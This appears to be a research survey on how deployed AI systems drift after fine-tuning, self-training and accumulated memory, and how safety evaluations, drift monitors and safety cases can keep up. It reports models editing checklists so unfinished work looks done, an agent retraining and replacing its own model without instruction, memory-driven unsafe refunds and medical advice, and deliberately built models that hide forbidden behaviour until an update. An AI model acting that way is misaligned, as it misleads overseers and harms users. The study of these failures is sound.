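
Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on insecure code and other copies on secure code, which separates the effect of the insecure content from that of fine-tuning in general. The models completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, while three showed it in one run and seven in neither.

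A developer who tests a model and later repeats the training with the same data and settings but a different random seed may get a model that behaves differently. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 2.06 points below its twin in one run and 0.99 points below it in the other, and the second difference was not statistically significant.

Domingues and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models changed least. But Ministral also lost nearly 7 points of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, LoRA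 adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so its small change may reflect a weak update rather than a robust model.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. Safety barely changed in these controls, which is the best evidence that an ordinary update can leave safety intact, at least with LoRA, a low learning rate, a single pass through the data and good answers. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and cite an earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.5% in one class of models. Nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of the fine-tuned models in use, so there is no good estimate of how often ordinary updates leave safety intact.

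The findings on model size also differ. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they didn't test that range.

The original eight questions missed much of the change in behaviour, which is more worrying for anyone relying on a standard test. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

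### Explanations and ways to limit it

Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains, the model may pick up the bad intent implied by the data, or the training process may favour broad changes. Each has support from different models and datasets, so there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between them.

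Studies of the models' internal activations, the signals that pass between layers, show that the change is shared across subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning also gave some indication of which questions would later draw misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from zero to 40.7%. Shifting its activations in a direction associated with honesty in the original model then cut the rate to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

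The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In one DeepSeek run this was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the task. The seven runs with emergent misalignment also averaged 93%, with a low of 75%. They couldn't save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

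The conclusion that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining seems too strong. A checkpoint counts as safe if 720 completions show no significant difference, and under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Other remedies have similar gaps. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a change to the training prompts that reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

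### How "goblin" spread

A trained habit can also spread when nobody has included bad data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often in metaphors. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for the style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

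The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average. During training, the reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, as in the retraining loops of the previous section.

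OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o because the company measured the habit during training both with and without the triggering instructions. However, there is no comparison with a model trained without the reward. The habit was also harmless and easy to count. OpenAI first measured it in November 2025, after a safety researcher noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include the word in a check. A subtler habit, such as a slight tendency to play down risks, can't be counted by searching for a single word.

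### Models that train themselves

In the cases above, people chose the training data or the reward. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had produced their own training data. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model invent programming problems and solve them, while a computer checks the solutions by running the code. The method does not reward unsafe behaviour.

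| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, before and after | Refusals to write malicious code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.0%, 59.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 64.8%, 57.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B coder | 70.5%, 63.5% | 31.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B coder | 66.5%, 60.8% | 32.5%, 5.0% |

The first column comes from a test with 400 requests, so chance could explain a drop of 4.5 points in a single model. But Shao and colleagues made 14 such comparisons across four safety tests, and safety fell in every one. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested after every tenth step, safety declined gradually.

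Before self-training, the models already gave unsafe responses to about a third of the requests. Shao and colleagues compared each model only with its earlier version, not with a version trained for as long on human-written problems. The results show that self-training can erode safety, but not that it is worse than other training.

They also tested an agent that operates a computer and sets its own practice tasks based on its failures. It acted unsafely in 55.3% of risky tasks, up from 39.5%, although it improved in one category, tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Safety training afterwards helped only partly, raising the 7B base model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64%.

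An agent may also start the retraining itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. The company also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, which affected every application using that model.

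### Do widely used models learn from live use?

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that any widely used chatbot updates its weights continuously from live use. Pacchiardi and colleagues described such updates in May 2026 as still under research. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers may collect users' feedback, but they train a new version separately and test it before release. Praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes current AIs as relying on written notes to carry what they learn from one session to the next.

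This evidence isn't conclusive. It covers language models but not recommendation systems, and a product launched since May could be an exception. Outsiders also can't easily check, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models, as the Oxford initiative points out.

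## Can a model with fixed weights change through its context and memory?

Yes. The weights fix how a language model responds to each possible input, but the input usually includes the conversation so far as well as the user's latest request. It often also includes notes from earlier sessions and the results of earlier actions. The same weights can therefore produce different answers to the same request.

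When a session ends, the model loses the conversation and any behavior that depends on it. But stored notes last into later sessions, where they may affect people who had nothing to do with the original conversation.

### A refund rule over ten cases

Imagine a customer-service agent for a shop that gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. After each case, the customer rates the agent, always giving five stars for a refund and one star for a refusal. The agent stores every action that earned five stars and retrieves these actions as guidance. Its weights lead it to grant a refund within 30 days of purchase, or up to five days later than the latest refund in its memory.

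| Case | Days since purchase | Limit the agent applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | Refuse |
| 2 | 28 | 30 | Refund |
| 3 | 33 | 33 | Refund |
| 4 | 37 | 38 | Refund |
| 5 | 41 | 42 | Refund |
| 6 | 46 | 46 | Refund |
| 7 | 70 | 51 | Refuse |
| 8 | 50 | 51 | Refund |
| 9 | 55 | 55 | Refund |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | Refund |

The agent refuses a 60-day request in case 1 and grants an identical one in case 10. No refund is more than five days later than one already in memory, so a supervisor who compares each refund with recent ones would see nothing unusual. The limit can only rise, because the agent doesn't store refusals, which earn one star. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, similarly calculates that a 1% loss of general safety per generation, too small for a check of any one generation to catch, compounds to about 40% after 50 generations.

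Drift can also be sudden. If a manager orders a refund after 90 days as a favour and the customer gives five stars, the agent's limit jumps to 95 days.

### Reward hacking without training

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It was known mainly as a training problem until 2024, when Alexander Pan and colleagues described how feedback loops could cause it in context. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. This summary comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a different team that studied whether the score itself could become misleading.

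In that study, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays and another copy scored them, over five rounds. The scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the last round had made the essays worse. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the humans'. All three copies had the same weights, so the inflated scores came from the shared history. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect.

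In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task they could pass only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its previous attempts and scores and reflect on them, it did so in 2% of runs. Stronger models did it far more often, in up to 97% of runs. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier, 10,000 attempts without such an edit imply a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but only for attempts that start with an empty context.

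*COBALT* (2026) still found considerable in-context reward hacking in the latest models when they revised code in response to faulty test results.

### What stored memories did in experiments

Shao and colleagues, whose self-training experiments appeared in the previous section, also tested memory. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and store the strategies that worked. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 without the stored strategies and 87 with them. The prompt with the strategies also told the agent to learn from past successes, and they did not test an equally long prompt about something else, so the drop in refusals may come partly from that instruction or the added length.

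Their customer-service experiment resembles the refund example. An agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every tenth round the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating shortly before.

In a third experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. Each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance came with records of past successes and failures that favoured a bad shortcut. One medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. The researchers made the records misleading on purpose, so the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not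 how often they arise in use.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar 40-case test on 11 newer models. These are the average shares of unsafe responses.

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
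| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an important exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe responses, with or without memory, although Shao and colleagues had listed its predecessor among the models that failed. So a model can use memory without copying its bad examples. With only forty cases, however, its true failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 7%. The two studies also share several researchers and used the same model as a judge, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

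A stored tool is also a kind of memory. Liu and colleagues had agents write a small program for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task where security mattered. For example, a program that unpacks any archive is dangerous if a later archive is built to overwrite system files. Depending on the model, agents reused their own programs unsafely in 24% to 56% of 25 cases. In another test, they failed to reject 82% to 95% of 371 software projects with hidden malicious code. This second result shows a serious weakness in how well models inspect new code, but it is little evidence of drift.

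Memory can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that held their core instructions. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks hidden in web pages. With the rewritten file, each model fell for one to six fewer attacks than with its original file. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety.

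### Harmless notes and long contexts

Unlike these experiments, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as an agent accumulates ordinary work. The study first ran an email agent through 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before it collapsed. Violations such as leaking private information built up over time, but they also built up for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

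To separate the two effects, the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at intervals and gave every copy the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything new. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through past interactions, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent items. Shuffling the past interactions didn't remove the rise, so the rise came mainly from what the memory contained. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause violations, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use.

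Some of the violations came from summaries. In one case, the memory system had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and it stored a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, although no email had said they would receive that amount.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a user's computer, using three Claude models and GPT-5.4. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine notes about software work, then gave them tasks that could expose passwords. Exposures increased with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and software tested. The researchers suggest that long notes dilute the safety instructions, and that routine talk of configuration files makes handling passwords seem normal. The experiment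 can't separate these explanations, because adding notes also added talk of configuration.

Whether a longer memory harms an agent's performance can depend on how the agent stores its experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested agents on a simulated shopping site. When the agents distilled their experience into general lessons, their success rate fell from 64% with 8 past examples to 20% with 128, the same as with no memory. When they kept the full records instead, performance did not fall as the number of examples grew.

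Repeatedly rewriting its notes made GPT-5.4 worse at puzzles it could already solve. Without memory, it could solve all 19 visual puzzles in a set. When it updated its notes after every puzzle, with the correct solutions available, it solved only about half of them after ten rounds. Notes written in one pass over all the puzzles did no harm. The model lost ability, not safety, but a safety rule in the notes would go through the same rewriting and could also lose its exceptions.

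### Is anything nonstationary if the function is fixed?

One could object that none of this is change in the control-theoretic sense. The weights and the program that writes and retrieves notes are both fixed, so the memory is just another state variable, like an adaptive controller's gain. On this view, the refund agent in case 10 is the same system as in case 1, in a different state.

This is correct and useful in practice, because a developer can save the memory, reload it later and reproduce the behaviour. That made the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues possible. It also gives a complete analysis of the refund agent. The only state that matters is the latest refund in memory, and it is clear from the rule that this number never falls.

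But a fixed rule makes a system safe only if somebody has checked the states it will reach. A language model's memory can't be reduced to one number. Just 100 notes that may each be present or absent give $2^{100}$ possible memories, and a safety test typically starts from an empty memory or a handful of others. The refund agent passes any test of the 60-day request that starts from an empty memory, however many times the developer repeats it. The objection also leaves out the customers, who will make later requests if they learn that the shop pays late refunds. No fixed rule in the software describes that change in their behavior.

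### Resetting, reviewing and restricting memory

The refund agent shows how the main remedies differ.

| Remedy after case 10 | Resulting limit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new session | 65 days, as before | Clears the conversation but not the stored refunds |
| Delete the whole memory | 30 days | Loses useful notes, and the drift can start again |
| Review the memory and delete refunds made after day 30 | 33 days | Somebody has to find the bad entries |
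| From the start, store only refunds made within 30 days | Never above 35 days | Somebody has to write the restriction in advance |

Of these measures, only restricting what the agent can write to memory prevents the drift, much as projection keeps an adaptive controller's parameters within set bounds. A fixed check outside the model would be stricter, because it could block every automatic refund after day 30 regardless of what the memory contains. Both the restriction and the check are harder to write when the unwanted lesson is something like "reassure the patient".

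Memory gets harder to review as it is stored in more places. Liu and colleagues counted six places where OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, keeps what it has learned, including log files, program code and its core instructions. Summaries cause another difficulty, since deleting the two severance emails would leave the range of £15,000 to £25,000 in the summary. Keeping the original records helps with this, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also helps performance. Agents that could choose what to keep mostly kept raw records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents forced to summarise.

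An automatic filter is a partial defense. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical test and 98% in the university test, though its scores imply that around half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning triggers only a minor response, such as answering without memory. Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules, is less effective. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, this instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54% to 67%, still far below the original 99%.

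Changes to an agent's context and memory are easier to undo than a weight update. Stored notes are usually text that a person can read, date and delete one at a time, while a lesson learned in training is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but loses everything else the update taught. If the developer instead clears the context, deletes every stored note and tool, and resets any changed settings, the agent returns to the state they originally tested, and the original test results apply again.

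However, a reset doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The shop has paid the late refunds, and its customers may expect more. If the developer has trained a newer model on the agent's conversations, deleting the memory will not remove the habit from that model's weights.

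## Can a safety evaluation stay valid after the system changes?

Some of the evidence can carry over, but good test results don't show how a model will behave after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still behave very differently after one small, harmless update.

### Same answers, different weights

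Take a model with one input and two weights, $y = w_2w_1x$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ both give $y = x$, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two models apart. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which is $w_2x$ for $w_1$ and $w_1x$ for $w_2$. To first order, the output then changes by

$$\Delta y = -\alpha\,s\,x^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

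where $s$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The sum of squares is 2 for the first model and about 10,000 for the second, so the same step moves the second model about 5,000 times as far. Suppose that $x = 1$, the training target is 1.1, the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.001. The first model's output rises from 1 to 1.0002, and the second's rises from 1 to 2.

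Large networks allow the same trick with matrices. If two neighbouring layers multiply the input by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$, replacing them with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every answer unchanged, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels. But $A$ affects how the model learns. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose $A$ so that a single training step on almost any data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers that a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters. (Shamma and Athans had a similar warning about controllers that respond identically at every frozen setting.)

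The experiments used a different method because the aim was to produce the effect in real language models. Bakman and colleagues trained "fragile" versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before a single training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca and badly after it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after that step.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct answers to trivia questions | Score for recalling private facts (0 to 1) |
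|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5%, 97.3% | 58.8%, 58.2% | 0, 0 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4%, 8.5% | 54.9%, 6.2% | 0, 1 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2%, 80.9% | 63.5%, 67.2% | 0.13, 0.15 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8%, 4.4% | 61.4%, 12.6% | 0, 1 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored as safer than the original on AdvBench, so a buyer relying on that test would have chosen the fragile model.

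Bakman and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them, though they think milder forms may occur naturally. The original models barely changed under the same update. The researchers also tried to build models that would fail after a step a tenth as large, but those models either failed the tests before the update or didn't change much after it. Because the fragile language models weren't exact copies of safe ones, a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a dishonest developer could add the questions from any known test to the training data.

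So the result shows that good answers today don't guarantee good answers after an update. It doesn't show that most updates are dangerous. An evaluator with access to the weights can also update a copy of the model and test it again, which the theorem doesn't account for. But the choice of update matters. After one step on mathematics problems, the fragile Llama still gave safe responses to 92.3% of the harmful requests, so an evaluator who tried only that update would have passed the model.

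### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing copies of a learning system over long sequences of experience. Evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let each one learn as it would in use. Some copies would receive inputs written by the evaluators, including attacks. Others would interact with simulated users who respond to their actions, or would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and then switch learning back on.

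The sandbox runs would help evaluators learn which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how a particular deployed copy's behaviour will change. For the second purpose, evaluators would use the runs to train a monitor that forecasts a system's later behaviour from its present state and expected inputs. The monitor would also have to report how uncertain each forecast is. The paper cites one precedent, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

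Sampling provides limited evidence about rare paths. If 300 sandbox runs all end well, the zero-failure calculation used earlier supports the claim that fewer than 1% of such runs end badly. A company with 10,000 deployed copies could still have up to 100 that end badly. This bound also assumes that the simulated users resemble the real ones, which would be hard to establish for a new product.

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially. If differences doubled with every session, measuring a system's state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only ten sessions. The other is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. For example, testing the refund agent in a sandbox without managers would never reveal its sudden jump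 after a manager's favour. Testers can prove that either problem exists from one bad run, but they can't rule it out however many good runs they see.

The suggested remedy is to design systems that are easier to evaluate. An update rule could make differences shrink, as retraining with a gain below one does. A developer could also let a system accumulate experience only while forecasts remain reliable, or roll back its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These designs are sensible, but the position paper proposing them contains no experiments, and developers would be free to ignore its advice.

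### A limit on how far a model may move

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several other ways to keep an evaluation useful and says that none is fully developed. The most direct is a drift limit, which lets a deployed model keep changing as long as it stays within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested.

The difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ are about 99 units apart but produce identical behavior, while a change of 0.01 in one weight doubled the second model's output. A limit on the size of the weight change would therefore rule out a harmless change while still allowing a dangerous one.

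Real models show a less extreme version of the problem. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved 468 checkpoints. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. They then calibrated different measurements on other training data and tested how well each identified the dangerous checkpoints.

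| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Change along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Total weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, so it would make a poor limit. Measuring the change in each layer separately worked much better, but still missed about one in six.

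A developer can instead measure how behaviour changes. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions as the share of requests for which the outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. If 100 out of 10,000 requests change, the drift is 1%. Those changes could be 100 improvements or 100 harmful requests that the new version answers, so somebody has to read them. The measure also misses a change from good medical advice to bad, because the outcome in both cases is an answer. *RADE* recommends using drift to find cases for inspection. That seems right, because a limit on drift would treat all changes as equally serious.

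### Looking inside the model

The last row of the table is an example of internal monitoring. For each of seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and acceptance of correction, Nghiem and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a model's internal activations under instructions that expressed the trait and under instructions that contradicted it. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements.

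This is good evidence that internal monitoring can work in a familiar setting, but the monitor was much less reliable elsewhere. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this. Calibration requires examples of dangerous training, which a developer facing a new kind of failure may not have.

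The monitor also didn't usually give advance warning. Across 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it takes little enough compute to run every few steps.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the same internal readings to models fine-tuned on medical advice. In one model, the shift in the power-seeking reading from training on correct advice was about twice the additional shift from harmful advice, although the correct advice hadn't made the model's behaviour less aligned. A large shift therefore shows that something has changed, but a developer must compare it with the shift from harmless training to know whether the change is bad.

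### When to test again

A drift reading could trigger a full safety test, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor for this purpose. The simplest trigger is any change to the weights. This works for a developer who releases a new version every month, but not for a system that changes after every conversation or one that changes without any update.

Kaplan's main experiment shows how that can happen. He fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and asked each version questions such as whether it would accept more resources than its task required. When it could reason before answering, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers gave the acceptable response about as often as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. The share of harmful medical answers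 rose from 2% to 42%.

Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which changes neither the weights nor the memory. A rule that triggers re-testing only when the weights change wouldn't apply, and a re-test in the default setting would pass the model. Kaplan's results come from two small models he deliberately trained on bad advice, but an easy precaution is to test with reasoning on and off, and to test again when an operator changes the setting.

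A re-test must also be large enough to detect the change that matters. Kaplan estimated how much of a difference was due to chance by asking an unchanged model the same questions twice. For his tests of self-interest and acceptance of oversight, with 30 basic questions each in six wordings, the smallest drops he could reliably detect were roughly 3 to 11 points. For his test with 35 harmful requests, they were 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes four times as many questions. For robots that turn images and instructions directly into movements, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes exhaustive re-testing as impractical because the range of possible inputs is so large.

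### Keeping some parts fixed

Another proposal on the Oxford initiative's list is to put safety behaviour in a part of the system that doesn't learn and let only the other parts adapt. To rely on this, a developer has to show that the adaptable parts can't change what the fixed part achieves.

Freezing a model's original weights isn't enough to keep a safety evaluation valid, because added weights can change the model's answers. Kaplan's LoRA fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained added ones. When all the training answers were harmful and reasoning was off, the added weights cut one model's rate of acceptable responses from 83% to 45%.

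Separation does work when the fixed part can override the part that changes, as the monitor can in a Simplex system. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a fixed filter on its answers. A filter can catch known kinds of harmful text, but Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a learning system may develop new kinds that the filter misses.

### Certifying a system continuously

Under continuous certification, a regulator would monitor a system's behaviour throughout its use instead of approving it once. This would require current safety measurements for every version in service. If each user's copy learns separately, there may be as many versions as users. Running Kaplan's three tests once takes 790 answers, so testing a million personal copies once would take 790 million answers. A regulator would have to test a sample and accept that some bad copies would go unnoticed for a while.

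Testing a system while it learns can also change it. The Oxford initiative warns that a model might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, as in the sandbox proposal, but they need regular access to the developer's system to make the copy. The initiative describes continuous certification as an idea to develop and reports no trial of it, so its value for learning systems is unproven.

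### Safety cases that change with the system

None of these measurements shows by itself whether a system is still safe enough for its purpose. To argue that it is, developers write a safety case, which breaks a claim such as "this car is safe on these roads" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. When the system changes, they can check which claims the change affects.

The most detailed method for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system's safety, turn this into requirements for the component, and justify the data, training, tests and deployment. They repeat the deployment stage whenever they install an update. AMLAS is mainly for components trained on labelled examples before deployment,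 not for chatbots.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a procedure for retraining. Developers build monitors from the assumptions in the safety case. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the component, experts work out which claims are affected. They may decide to restrict where the system operates, or to retrain the component and repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS.

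*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that stores each piece of safety evidence as a measurement or formula with searchable tags, and marks in red any evidence that a change to the system has made invalid. In the easiest case, all the evidence still holds after the change, but in harder cases developers have to collect new evidence or rebuild the safety argument.

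### One update to a road-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues use a road-sign detector as their example. Suppose its developer retrains it to find more stop signs at night. The developer adds 200 images from the test set to the training data because the old version missed the signs in them. According to the safety case, the car may encounter fog up to level 0.45 on the test's scale. The old detector met its requirement up to level 0.5, but the new one meets it only up to 0.4.

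| Claim in the safety case | After the update | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a stop sign could cause a crash, so the detector must find signs in time | Survives | Nothing, if the car's task and operating conditions are the same |
| The original training images have accurate labels | Survives | Check the labels on the new images |
| The test images played no part in training | Fails | Replace the 200 images |
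| The detector misses few enough signs | Needs new evidence | Repeat the test with the corrected set |
| The detector works in all the fog the car may meet | Fails | Retrain again, or keep the car out of fog above level 0.4 |
| The compressed version on the car's computer works well enough | Needs new evidence | Repeat the tests on that computer |
| Monitors will detect unsafe conditions | Needs new evidence | Change the fog limit and test the monitor |

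The overall claim does not hold until the developer has dealt with the fog. If the developer kept the car out of thick fog, a narrower claim would hold without further training.

This is much less work than writing a new safety case. *The missing link* (2021) explains that, for a perception component, the task determines the claims and the test sets, so retraining directly affects only the error rates. But the table covers only claims that somebody wrote down. If the new version mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign and the test images contain no such advertisement, it could still pass every row. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore calls for extra checks for unintended behaviour after a change to a learned component. Cheng and colleagues also suggest repeating some tests even when the analysis finds nothing wrong.

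Freezing part of the network could save more work. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to repeat the assurance of frozen parts. That seems reasonable for evidence about how those parts were trained, but the new layers may use the frozen layers' output differently, so developers still have to repeat the tests of the whole detector. Picardi and colleagues say they don't yet have a strategy for repeating only part of the assurance when a component learns in increments. Paterson and colleagues also list how to keep test evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open question.

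Designers sometimes have to revisit the first stage because of what they learn once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers hadn't identified this hazard, so they had to review the original analysis as well as the test results.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

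*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left for further research the question of when and how to update a case after deployment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that the update followed a controlled procedure, that the new version did no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that safety indicators stay within preset limits during use. The developer also has to include a record of the approval. The paper's case study, on evaluating government tenders, uses a different template, so it doesn't test this one.

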